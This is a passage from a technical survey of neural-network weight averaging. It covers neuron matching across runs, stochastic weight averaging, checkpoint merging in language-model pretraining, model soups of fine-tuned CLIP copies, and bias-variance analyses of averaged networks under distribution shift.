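On CIFAR-10, joint matching recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but the mixtures were still about 78% accurate, compared with 94.4% for the ensemble. On Tiny ImageNet, it recovered less than a fifth. Lion and colleagues concluded that permutations cannot bring an ordinary deep ensemble into a single basin, and trained new members inside one basin instead.

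Better procedures for matching many networks may narrow the gap. The procedure in *Git Re-Basin* matches one network at a time to the mean of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the mean of unmatched networks need not lie in any basin, so it may be a useless target. It instead merges networks in pairs and then merges the results. For example, seven merges reduce eight networks to four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, but each network is matched to one that works.

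### Small gains close to one of the networks

Matching can slightly improve accuracy as well as remove the barrier between networks. Kiss and colleagues mixed the weights of matched pairs of 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that accuracy peaked at about 90% of one network and 10% of the other, then fell towards the midpoint. At 16 times the usual width, the mixture was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the network it was closer to. The gain was negligible at the usual width and at double width, and smaller at 32 times the usual width than at 16 times. It was larger for partly trained networks, reaching 0.73 points at epoch 60 of 250.

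An obvious explanation is that a small disturbance to the weights acts as regularization, meaning anything that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. If so, the direction of the disturbance should not matter. Kiss and colleagues tested this by moving each network the same fraction of the way towards other targets:

| Width | Matched network | Unmatched network | Random point | Matched network with random reflections |
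|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | +0.053 | −0.041 | −0.009 | −0.081 |
| 8 times | +0.118 | −0.041 | −0.012 | −0.094 |
| 16 times | +0.181 | −0.073 | −0.002 | −0.077 |

The random point was as far away as the matched network. The reflections moved each weight the same distance but reversed the direction for about half of them, chosen at random. Only moving towards a matched, trained network helped.

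Another simple explanation is that random scatter in the mixture's logits changed the predicted classes. Apart from this scatter, the logits were almost a constant multiple of the original network's, and multiplying all the logits by a positive constant cannot change the predicted class. Kiss and colleagues tested the explanation by rescaling the original network's logits and adding random noise of the same size as the scatter. Accuracy did not improve, and it fell when the size of the noise varied with the logit.

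These controls rule out generic noise, but not every kind of regularization. When the mixture corrected a mistake, its answer matched the second network's top choice hardly more often than it matched an unrelated third network's, so the second network does not seem to pass on its own answers. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the second network instead provides an "informed" regularization, a direction in which small changes tend to help, but they leave the question open.

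They also combined both kinds of averaging. They mixed some of B's weights into A, ran the resulting network and B on each input, and averaged the two sets of logits. They chose the shares on one part of the test images and measured accuracy on the rest:

| Method | Accuracy at epoch 60 | Accuracy at epoch 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 89.99% | 94.96% |
| Mixed weights only | 91.27% | 95.16% |
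| Logit ensemble | 92.37% | 95.79% |
| Mixed weights and logits | 92.61% | 95.85% |

The combination beat the plain logit ensemble at both stages, but by the end of training it led by only 0.06 points, while results typically varied by 0.26 points between pairs. Part of the lead may come from having two shares to adjust instead of one. The method saves no computation over an ordinary ensemble of two, since both run two networks on every input.

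## Averaging checkpoints from one training run

Checkpoints from one training run do not need neuron matching, because training changes the weights in small steps and the neurons stay in the same order. Late checkpoints also usually share a basin, since the basin is determined early in training. This makes a single run the easiest source of networks to average, and several developers of large language models now release averages of their last checkpoints.

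One explanation of why this helps is that the averaged network stands in for an ensemble of the checkpoints. The other is that averaging removes noise that a high learning rate leaves in the weights, much as lowering the learning rate would.

### The algorithm

Stochastic weight averaging, the method of Izmailov and colleagues, adds little to ordinary training:

1. Train a network in the usual way for about 75% of the normal number of epochs, or for all of them.
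2. Continue with SGD at a fairly high learning rate, either constant or cyclical.
3. Add the current weights to a running mean at the end of every epoch (constant rate) or every cycle (cyclical rate).
4. Run the averaged network once over the training data to collect its batch normalization statistics.

In a cycle of $c$ steps, the learning rate falls linearly from $\eta_1$ to $\eta_2$ and then jumps straight back up. At step $i$ it is

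$$\eta(i) = (1 - t)\,\eta_1 + t\,\eta_2, \qquad t = \frac{((i-1) \bmod c) + 1}{c}$$

For example, with $\eta_1 = 0.05$, $\eta_2 = 0.01$ and $c = 4$, the learning rate goes through 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, then returns to 0.04. The method saves a checkpoint when the rate is lowest, as snapshot ensembles do. A constant rate explores more widely but gives worse checkpoints, because every step is large.

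The running mean needs only one extra copy of the weights. If $\bar w$ is the mean of $n$ checkpoints and $w$ is the next one, the update is

$$\bar w \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar w + w}{n+1}$$

A weight that averages 2 over three checkpoints and is 6 in the fourth gets a new mean of 3.

The last step, which is easy to forget, is to replace the means and standard deviations that batch normalization layers record during training. The averaged network was never trained, so it has no recorded values, and the members' values come from activations that differ from its own. One pass over the data computes the right values without changing any weights.

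### Why the mean falls inside the good region

Izmailov and colleagues found that their checkpoints lay near the edge of a low-error region under both the constant and the cyclical learning rate. To explain this, they cite Mandt and co-workers, who showed in 2017 that, under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on a minimum of the loss.

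In many dimensions, such draws almost never land near the centre. Suppose a network has a million weights, and each one varies around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.01. A checkpoint's distance from the centre is then about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10^6} = 10$, and almost always between 9.97 and 10.03. The mean of 25 independent checkpoints is only about $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$ away. Checkpoints saved close together are not independent, so their mean approaches the centre more slowly as more are averaged.

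The training and test landscapes do not match exactly, so a network at the edge of the region of low training loss may fall outside the region of low test error, while one near the centre probably stays inside.

### The tests of width

To compare flatness, Izmailov and colleagues took an averaged and a conventionally trained 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 and moved each network's weights in ten random directions. The two networks started with similar training losses, though the averaged one had about 1.5 percentage points less test error. The averaged network's weights also had to move much farther before its loss and error rose by the same amount.

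They then measured the loss along the straight line through the two networks. The conventional network was near the edge of a wide flat region, with a steep rise on one side, and the averaged network was further inside. Moving from the conventional network towards the averaged one lowered the test error, whereas moving in any random direction raised it. The training loss and the test error reached their lowest points far apart on the line.

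These tests support the picture of an edge and a centre, but the Gaussian model doesn't fit all the results. In that model, the mean of the checkpoints converges to the minimum of the training loss, but the averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss than the conventional one. The tests also don't show that width caused the better accuracy, because the two networks differed in other ways.

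### Accuracy against Fast Geometric Ensembling

Izmailov and colleagues compared the accuracy (in %) of their averaged networks with that of a conventional single run and of Fast Geometric Ensembling, whose ensembles had 6 to 12 members:

| Images and network | Single run | Ensemble | Averaged network, equal training | Averaged network, 1.5 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55 | 74.26 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
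| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.84 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.82 | 82.27 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25 | 93.52 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.28 | 95.45 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.18 | 96.36 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

On CIFAR-100 with equal training, the averaged network achieved 95% of the ensemble's gain over a single run for ResNet-164, 80% for VGG-16 and 44% for the Wide ResNet. With 50% more training, the Wide ResNet figure rose to 92%, but the ensemble did not get the extra training. On CIFAR-10, the averaged network beat the ensemble for all three architectures. Its lead at equal training was at most 0.11 points, about as much as results varied between repeated runs.

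The ensemble scores in the table come from the earlier paper by Garipov and co-workers, while the averaged networks come from new runs at a constant learning rate, so the table doesn't compare the two methods on the same checkpoints. Equal accuracy means that the methods work about equally well, not that the averaged network reproduces the ensemble's predictions. The evidence that it does is the earlier test of label agreement, which used the same checkpoints for both.

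Training for ten more epochs with a cyclical learning rate and averaging the checkpoints also raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94% for ResNet-152, and from 77.65% to 78.44% for DenseNet-161.

### Exponential averages and averages of the latest checkpoints

A running mean that counts every checkpoint equally is not the only choice. An exponential moving average gives old checkpoints steadily less weight:

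$$\bar w_k = \beta\,\bar w_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_k$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest checkpoint makes up 10% of the average, the one before it 9%, the next 8.1%, and so on. Latest weight averaging, which Jean Kaddour proposed in 2022, instead takes an equal mean of a fixed number of recent checkpoints and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

Both methods address a weakness of averaging weights from a whole run. Lakshmanan explains that early weights are often far from the solution, so including them pulls the mean away from it.

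*A Unified Analysis for Finite Weight Averaging* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the error from averaging the weights of the last $k$ of $T$ training steps, for $k$ up to half of $T$. The bound is proportional to $\log(T/k)/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$ for the last step alone. For 100,000 steps and $k = 1{,}000$, the logarithm falls from 11.5 to 4.6. The proof assumes a convex loss, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

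Izmailov and colleagues found that an exponential average of the weights performed about as well as the last checkpoint of a conventional run. They averaged over a run whose learning rate decayed, which may have left little for averaging to improve.

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) reports the largest comparison. They added exponential averages and latest-checkpoint averages to a carefully tuned optimizer on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical images. The averaged networks needed a mean of 78% of the usual number of steps to reach a fixed target score. Training on all the tasks took an estimated 636 GPU-hours without averaging, 548 with latest-checkpoint averages and 540 with exponential averages. Averaging over a window of about 1% of the run worked best. The speed-up is useful only if one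 knows the target in advance and can stop there. With a fixed training length, averaging improved the final scores only slightly.

### Averaging as a substitute for a lower learning rate

Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces the jitter in the weights, as averaging does. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how closely the two are related. Let $w_0, \dots, w_k$ be successive checkpoints, and let $g_i$ be the update between two of them, so that $w_i = w_{i-1} - g_i$. An average with shares $c_j$ that sum to one is then

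$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\, w_j = w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j\Big) g_i$$

Each update affects only the checkpoints saved after it, so later updates count less in the average. With four equally weighted checkpoints, the average includes 75%, 50% and 25% of the three updates, as if the learning rate had decayed linearly. Suppose a parameter takes the values 10, 7, 8 and 6. The updates subtracted from it are 3, −1 and 2, and $10 - (0.75 \cdot 3 - 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 2) = 7.75$, which is also the mean of the four values. Weighting the checkpoints unequally imitates other decay curves.

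The identity is exact, but averaging is not equivalent to decaying the learning rate. The updates come from a run that kept taking large steps, and a run with a falling learning rate would have reached different weights and computed different gradients.

In the constant-rate run of Izmailov and colleagues, averaging raised accuracy from about 65% to 81.7%, which fits this explanation well. Learning-rate decay achieves nearly all of that gain too, since a conventional run came within a percentage point of the averaged network's accuracy.

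Ajroldi and colleagues found that averages of checkpoints from a long run performed much like a run with a shorter decay schedule, which explains why averaging reached the targets sooner. They also found that averaging helped a speech-recognition model a great deal when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to half its peak. When the rate fell to zero, the averaged network performed almost the same as the last checkpoint.

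Replacing the learning-rate schedule entirely with averaging gave worse results on every task except the medical images, where scores varied widely between runs. Averaging therefore acts like a short decay but does not seem to replace a long one, at least in the simple forms that Ajroldi and colleagues tried.

### The river and its walls

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, describe the late stage of language-model training as movement along a river valley. The loss falls slowly along the river and rises steeply in every other direction, like the valley's walls. Each step moves the weights slightly downstream but also bounces them between the walls.

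If a wall has curvature $\lambda$ and the gradient noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance from the river in that direction settles at

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\lambda - \eta\lambda^2}$$

For small learning rates $\eta$, this noise is nearly proportional to $\eta$. Averaging $N$ checkpoints divides it by about $N$ if they are far enough apart for their bounces to be independent, so averaging two checkpoints removes about as much noise as halving the learning rate.

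Zhou and colleagues tested this picture by training language models with between 124 million and 2 billion weights. Along the straight line between two neighbouring checkpoints, the loss was lowest near the middle, as expected if the checkpoints were on opposite walls of a valley. They then averaged eight checkpoints at a time, 500 steps apart. Between neighbouring averages, the loss fell steadily from the older to the newer.

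They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For five consecutive averages, one direction accounted for over 94% of the variance, while the variance of the original checkpoints was spread over several directions.

The 94% is weaker evidence for a river than it looks, because consecutive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints. Each move from one average to the next is therefore the mean of eight original moves, and successive moves are nearly parallel. For five such averages of a random walk in many dimensions, the squared distances between averages one, two, three and four places apart are in the proportions 8 : 30 : 64 : 108, close to the 8 : 32 : 72 : 128 of a straight line. One direction would then explain about 96% of the variance, although the walk had no preferred direction. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues'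 argument that smoothing a random walk would not produce a single dominant direction.

The result is evidence against the weights only bouncing around a fixed point, because the share would then be about 65%. The loss measurements are better evidence that the weights were making progress along the valley. When Zhou and colleagues continued along the main direction past the newest average, the validation loss fell further, which a random walk would not explain.

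### Noise removed and progress lost

If the weights are still moving downstream, an average is out of date. Eight checkpoints 500 steps apart have a mean age of 1,750 steps. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, therefore mix the last checkpoint $w_T$ with the mean $\bar w$ of the recent ones:

$$(1-\alpha)\,w_T + \alpha\,\bar w$$

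At $\alpha = 0$ this is the last checkpoint, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the plain average. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the end of training, the expected loss is

$$R(\alpha) = R(0) + \alpha\,(\text{lag} - \text{noise}) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,C$$

where "lag" is the cost of moving back towards older weights, "noise" is the benefit of cancelling fluctuations, and $C$ is a positive constant. A little averaging helps if the noise term is larger than the lag term, but past some point more averaging hurts.

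One test of this averaged eight checkpoints, 32 steps apart, from a language model with 286 million weights. The learning rate fell to 5% of its peak. Compared with no averaging, the best mixture ($\alpha = 0.40$) lowered the validation loss by 0.0008 bits per byte of text, while the plain average raised it by 0.0007.

Next they stopped the learning rate from falling as far, and measured how the loss changed compared with the run that ended at 5%. These results use $\alpha = 0.55$:

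| Final learning rate (share of peak) | Last checkpoint | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.0009 | −0.0005 |
| 15% | +0.0038 | −0.0008 |

A higher final rate made the last checkpoint worse and the mixture better, although the mixture's improvement at 10% was within the uncertainty. The difference between the two columns was positive in all five repetitions. Combining a higher final rate with averaging in a larger model reduced the loss from 0.7202 to 0.7196, a real gain but under 0.1%.

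The benefit of averaging probably depends on the learning rate at the end of training, which may also explain a disagreement in earlier work. Huang and colleagues note that Sanyal and colleagues reported in 2023 that averaging helps more at high learning rates. Ajroldi and colleagues saw no such benefit, but they varied only the peak learning rate and still let it decay to zero.

### What would separate the two explanations

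Most of this evidence fits both explanations. As the learning rate falls, there is less noise for averaging to cancel, but the checkpoints also become more alike, so an ensemble of them would gain less too. A higher final rate increases both noise and diversity, so the greater benefit of averaging at high rates doesn't show which explanation is right.

A better test is to compare the averaged network with the prediction ensemble of the same checkpoints. If the averaged network is clearly more accurate than the ensemble, or often predicts different classes, it is not simply approximating the ensemble. This could happen when the checkpoints lie far up the walls of the loss basin, where the loss curves steeply and averaging weights can help more than averaging predictions.

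A close match would be less conclusive, because cancelling noise and averaging predictions are the same thing for a model that is linear in its weights. For example, if the model $f = w \cdot x$ has a best weight of 1 and checkpoints at 0.5 and 1.5, the averaged model and the ensemble both compute exactly $x$, so both have removed the noise. It would help to train a third network from the same starting point with a falling learning rate, and to check whether the averaged network's predictions are closer to that network's or to the ensemble's.

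The label-agreement test by Izmailov and colleagues supports the ensemble explanation, but only for checkpoints that were close together and individually good. They did not report an ensemble of the 65% checkpoints, where the noise explanation is strongest. The language-model experiments mainly compare the averaged model with single checkpoints and with runs whose learning rate decayed.

### Merging checkpoints in language-model pretraining

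Developers of language models usually call this kind of averaging "merging". Many of them train with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls at the end. Merging can replace the decay phase or follow it.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoint averaging at ByteDance on models with up to 200 billion weights. Most were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Averaging checkpoints from the part of training with a constant learning rate raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion.

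The best spacing between checkpoints grew with the size of the model. Merging three checkpoints gave an overall score nearly one point lower than merging 15, and Li, Ma and colleagues settled on ten as a compromise. Early in training, wide spacing made the merged model worse than the unmerged one, because the oldest checkpoints were still poor. Giving newer checkpoints more weight helped at that stage, but later the weighting hardly mattered.

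They also split a run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch on 250 billion more, one at a constant learning rate and the other with a decaying one. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch were clearly better than the decayed branch at first and about equal to it later. A developer can therefore use merging to estimate how good a model would be after decay without running the decay.

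Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison at Ant Group, starting from a model that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. After 400 billion more, the merged model averaged 63.95 on their tests and the decayed model 62.67. They used the same tests to choose the best checkpoint for each method and tried several merging windows, so the 1.3-point gap may somewhat overstate the benefit of merging. The length of the window mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it.

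These results look more favourable than those of Ajroldi and colleagues, who could not replace learning-rate decay with averaging. One likely reason is that the decay phase in these language models was short compared with the rest of the run, and averaging imitates a short decay best.

Two reports from August 2026 describe merging in finished models. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with 688 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active for each token. SK Telecom merged the model's last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones, and found the result stronger than any of the six. The merge included the weights of the router, which chooses the experts that process each token, because leaving them out worked less well. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model, trained on a budget of about $5,000, that was released as an equal average of six late checkpoints.

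| Model | Checkpoints merged | Tokens between checkpoints | Tokens from first to last | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 13 billion weights | 10 | 8 billion | 72 billion | constant, at its peak |
| ByteDance, 100 billion weights | 10 | 80 billion | 720 billion | constant, at its peak |
| A.X K2 | 6 | 1.6 billion | 8 billion | constant, a tenth of its peak |
| Puro-2B | 6 | mostly 0.63 billion | 2.95 billion | constant |

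The window for A.X K2 covers only about 0.1% of its pretraining, a tenth of the share that worked best for Ajroldi and colleagues. At a low learning rate, checkpoints this close together probably differ little, so merging them is safe but improves the model less. Li, Ma and colleagues likewise found that merging helped less once the learning rate had become very low.

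## Averaging several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network

Checkpoints from a single run share most of their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes, while separate runs differ more. People who fine-tune a pretrained network usually have several runs already, because the normal procedure is to try many training settings, keep the copy that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. *Model soups* proposed averaging the copies' weights instead.

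### The uniform and the greedy recipe

A uniform soup is the plain mean of all the copies' weights. It involves no choices, but a few bad copies can spoil it. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Measure every copy's accuracy on held-out data and sort the copies from best to worst.
2. Put the best copy in the soup.
3. Average the next copy's weights with those of the current members, and measure the accuracy of the result on the held-out data.
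4. Keep the new copy if the accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Go through the rest of the list in the same way, and return the equal average of all the members.

Suppose three copies score 80%, 79% and 76%. If averaging the first two copies gives a score of 80.5%, the second copy is kept. If adding the third then lowers the score to 78%, the third copy is left out, and the soup is the average of the first two.

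The greedy recipe starts from the best copy and never accepts a drop in accuracy on the held-out data, so the soup is at least as accurate as the best copy on that data. This may not hold on new data. Wortsman and colleagues also tried a learned soup, which sets each copy's share by gradient descent but has to hold all the copies in memory at once.

### Seventy-two copies of CLIP

For their main test, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP on ImageNet, randomly varying the learning rate, number of epochs, image distortions and other settings. They set aside about 2% of the training images for choosing which copies to combine. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five test sets of shifted images, such as sketches. The ensembles averaged the copies' logits.

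| Predictor | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best copy | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |

The two best copies differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifted images, so a copy's ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on new kinds of image. The greedy soup kept only five of the 72 copies. It beat the best copy by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points on the shifted images.

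The uniform soup and the plain ensemble give the fairest comparison between averaging weights and averaging predictions, because both use every copy. The ensemble was 1.2 points ahead on ImageNet, and the soup was 0.7 points ahead on the shifted images. The greedy versions choose their members separately, so the difference between them also depends on which copies each one kept. Choosing members by ImageNet accuracy raised both methods' accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on the shifted images.

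The uniform soup was less accurate than the best copy on ImageNet because some copies, mainly those fine-tuned with high learning rates, were separated from the others by a loss barrier. With 12 copies of ALIGN, another model pretrained on images and text, all the copies were accurate and the uniform soup beat the best one.

In *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) also found that ensembles generally did better than soups on ordinary test images. They compared the two on CIFAR-100 across several network designs. The soups were still competitive, and took only as much compute to run as one network.

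### Larger models and smaller soups

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with ViT-G, a very large image classifier that Google had pretrained on its own image collection. The greedy soup kept 14 of 58 copies and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record in 2022. The copy with the best held-out accuracy reached 90.72%. The difference is only about 110 of the 50,000 test images, but it was statistically significant. A greedy ensemble scored almost the same as the soup on ImageNet (90.93%) but lower on the shifted images (84.33%, against 85.02% for the soup).

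Each ViT-G copy was an exponential average of the weights over its run. Very long averages gave the best single copies, but both the soup and the ensemble had higher held-out accuracy when they combined copies with short averages. One likely reason is that averaging within a run and averaging across runs remove some of the same noise.

Gains on text were smaller. With 32 copies of BERT for each of four classification tasks, the greedy soup beat the best copy by 0.7 points on one task and 0.5 on another, and gave no improvement on the other two.

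The gain also depends on how the copies differ. Wortsman and colleagues took the vector from the pretrained weights to each copy's final weights and measured the angle between the vectors of two copies. The closer the angle was to 90 degrees, the more the averaged network's accuracy exceeded the mean accuracy of the two copies. Varying the learning rate, the seed or the image distortions gave wider angles.

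The geometry suggests a further reason for the gains on shifted images. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles have a mean of length 0.71, so averaging also moves the weights back towards the pretrained network. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it worse on other kinds of image, and moving back may undo some of that damage. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, measured the effect with just two fine-tuned copies and three shifted test sets:

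| Network | ImageNet | Average of three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 63.3% | 47.2% |
| The two fine-tuned copies | 78.2% and 78.4% | 41.3% and 41.9% |
| Average of the two copies | 79.0% | 43.6% |
| Model Stock | 79.7% | 48.9% |
| Search guided by sketches | 77.2% | 51.9% |

Model Stock, a method from Jang and co-workers, mixes some of the pretrained weights back in, layer by layer, according to a geometric rule. Buades and Lisani's own method, the search in the last row, tries steps towards and away from the pretrained weights and keeps those that raise accuracy on a sample of sketches, so it uses information about the shifted images that the other methods lack. The plain average recovered less than half of the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost on the shifted images, while the two methods that drew on the pretrained weights recovered all of it and more. Buades and Lisani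 did not compare their networks with an ensemble, so their experiment can't show how much of a soup's gain comes from imitating an ensemble.

### The four parts of the expected error

Ramé and colleagues explain the gains on shifted images by the likeness between an averaged network and an ensemble. They treat everything random about a training run, including the settings, the seed and the data order, as one random draw. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ averaged over all possible runs. In full, their decomposition of the expected squared error of an average of $M$ members is

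$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

The bias is $y - \bar f(x)$, the part of the error that all runs share. The variance and covariance are those of the members' predictions, as before. The locality term, $\bar\Delta^2$, is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and the farthest member.

The proof starts with the ensemble. Averaging predictions does not change the bias, because the mean of $M$ predictions has the same expected value as a single prediction. The variance of the mean is the average of the covariances over all $M^2$ ordered pairs of members. In $M$ of these pairs, both members are the same, so the covariance is a variance. The other $M(M-1)$ pairs contain two different members. These two kinds of pairs give the two middle terms. By the Taylor argument, replacing the ensemble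 with the averaged network adds an error of the order of the squared distance.

If the squared bias is 0.05, the variance 0.08 and the covariance 0.02, and we ignore the locality term, one network has an expected error of 0.13. Averaging two networks lowers it to 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10, and averaging twenty lowers it to 0.073. Averaging more networks cannot lower it below 0.07, the squared bias plus the covariance.

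Apart from the locality term, averaging the weights of $M$ runs lowers the expected error by $\frac{M-1}{M}(\text{var} - \text{cov})$ compared with a single run. The covariance can never exceed the variance, so averaging does no harm on average as long as the locality term is small. The formula does not give the sign or size of that term.

The decomposition assumes that the members are identically distributed, which seems false for checkpoints from one run because later ones have trained for longer. Ramé and colleagues address this by numbering the checkpoints in random order, which does not change their average.

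### Shifted inputs and shifted labels

Whether averaging helps under a shift depends on which term the shift enlarges. Ramé and colleagues use "diversity shift" for cases where the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when a network trained on photographs has to classify drawings. Here "diversity" does not refer to differences among the members. In correlation shift, the relation between input and label changes.

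Their argument that changed inputs raise the variance uses a simplified model of a very wide network, in which predictions depend on a measure of similarity $K$ between inputs. If the training examples $x_s$ have little in common with one another and each has similarity $\lambda$ to itself, then

$$\text{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_s K(x, x_s)^2$$

Suppose every input has similarity 1 to itself. If a test image has similarity 0.9 to one training image and 0 to the others, its prediction has a variance of 0.19 across runs. For a drawing with similarity 0.3 to that training image and 0 to the others, the variance is 0.91. The training data hardly constrain the prediction for the drawing, so separate runs give scattered answers, and averaging many runs cancels much of the scatter. In this idealized model, the network is linear in its weights, so the averaged network and the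 ensemble make identical predictions. Real fine-tuned networks are only roughly linear in their weights.

Correlation shift enlarges the bias. Let $f_S$ be the correct labelling in the training data and $f_T$ the correct labelling at test time. If the runs fit the training data well on average, then their mean prediction $\bar f$ is close to $f_S$, and the squared bias on inputs like those in the training data is about $(f_T - f_S)^2$. Averaging more networks doesn't reduce this bias, because it only brings the prediction closer to $f_S$.

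Changed inputs can also increase the bias. On inputs unlike anything in the training data, the runs may be wrong on average, and averaging doesn't reduce this error, which is a separate term in the decomposition. So when inputs shift, averaging helps only if the scatter between runs is large compared with the errors they share.

Ramé and colleagues tested the prediction about labels on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. In two of its three parts, the colour usually indicates the right label, and in the third it usually indicates the wrong one. When they trained on the first two parts and tested on the third, a single network had an accuracy of 10.3%, an ensemble of 20 had 9.9% and the weight average of the same 20 had 10.6%. Ensembling and weight averaging both failed because all the networks had learned to rely on colour. Methods designed to ignore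 such unstable clues did no better, except when they used data from the third part to choose among the trained networks, which raised their accuracy to about 59%.

### Diversity against locality

The covariance term adds less error when the members make different mistakes, and the locality term adds more error when their weights are far apart. Training the copies more differently usually makes both their mistakes and their weights differ more.

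Ramé and colleagues measured the diversity of two networks by dividing the number of different errors they make by the number of simultaneous errors. Averaging the weights of more diverse networks gave a larger gain over the networks' mean accuracy, and the gain per unit of diversity grew with the number of networks averaged. The researchers then collected 60 sets of weights from separate runs and 60 from one good run, and averaged increasing numbers of the best sets from each collection. Both averages started at the same accuracy, but the one from separate runs gradually became more accurate. Ramé and colleagues named their method of averaging weights from separate runs Diverse Weight Averaging.

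They measured several sources of diversity, but not all of them are usable:

| Difference between the runs | Effect on averaging the weights |
|---|---|
| Different training data | works |
| Different training objectives | works |
| Extreme ranges of training settings | fails |
| Output layers with different starting weights | worse than the ensemble |

With 20 members, combining copies trained with three different objectives raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.4% on the artworks in OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles.

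The conflict is clearest with learning rates. Ramé and colleagues found that pairs of networks trained at very different learning rates disagreed more in their predictions, but their averaged network performed worse than their ensemble. In *Model soups*, averages of random pairs of CLIP models had also performed worse than their ensembles at high learning rates.

A general bound makes the role of distance explicit. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, give it for two networks:

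$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(w_1) + \mathcal{L}(w_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{L}{8}\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$$

Here $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. They use the bound to explain why a shared pretrained start matters so much: it keeps the copies close together. However, the bound is of little practical use. With $L = 1$ and a distance of 10, it allows the loss to rise by 12.5, while random guessing among a thousand classes has a loss of only 6.9. The copies can also be much farther apart than the bound requires if the loss happens to be low between them.

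### Results on OfficeHome and DomainBed

In the earlier test on OfficeHome's artworks, the average of 20 copies that started from the same output layer and were trained with mild settings scored slightly higher than their ensemble. With 60 copies, the averaged network scored 67.7% and the ensemble 66.5%. When the copies started from different output layers, the ensemble of 60 scored 68.5%, the best result of the comparison, and the averaged network scored 65.9%.

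DomainBed is a wider test, with five collections of images that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches. The network trains on all the domains but one and takes its test on the last. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been through pretraining on ImageNet. In the results below, all copies started from the same trained output layer:

| Predictor | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
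|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network by validation | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Average within one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| Average of 20 runs, greedy choice | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Average of 20 runs | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Average of 60 runs | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

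Most of the gain over a single network, 1.5 of 2.4 points, came from averaging within one run. Averaging across separate runs added as much as 0.9 points more. The 60 runs also used three different splits of the data, so the last row reflects both more members and more varied data.

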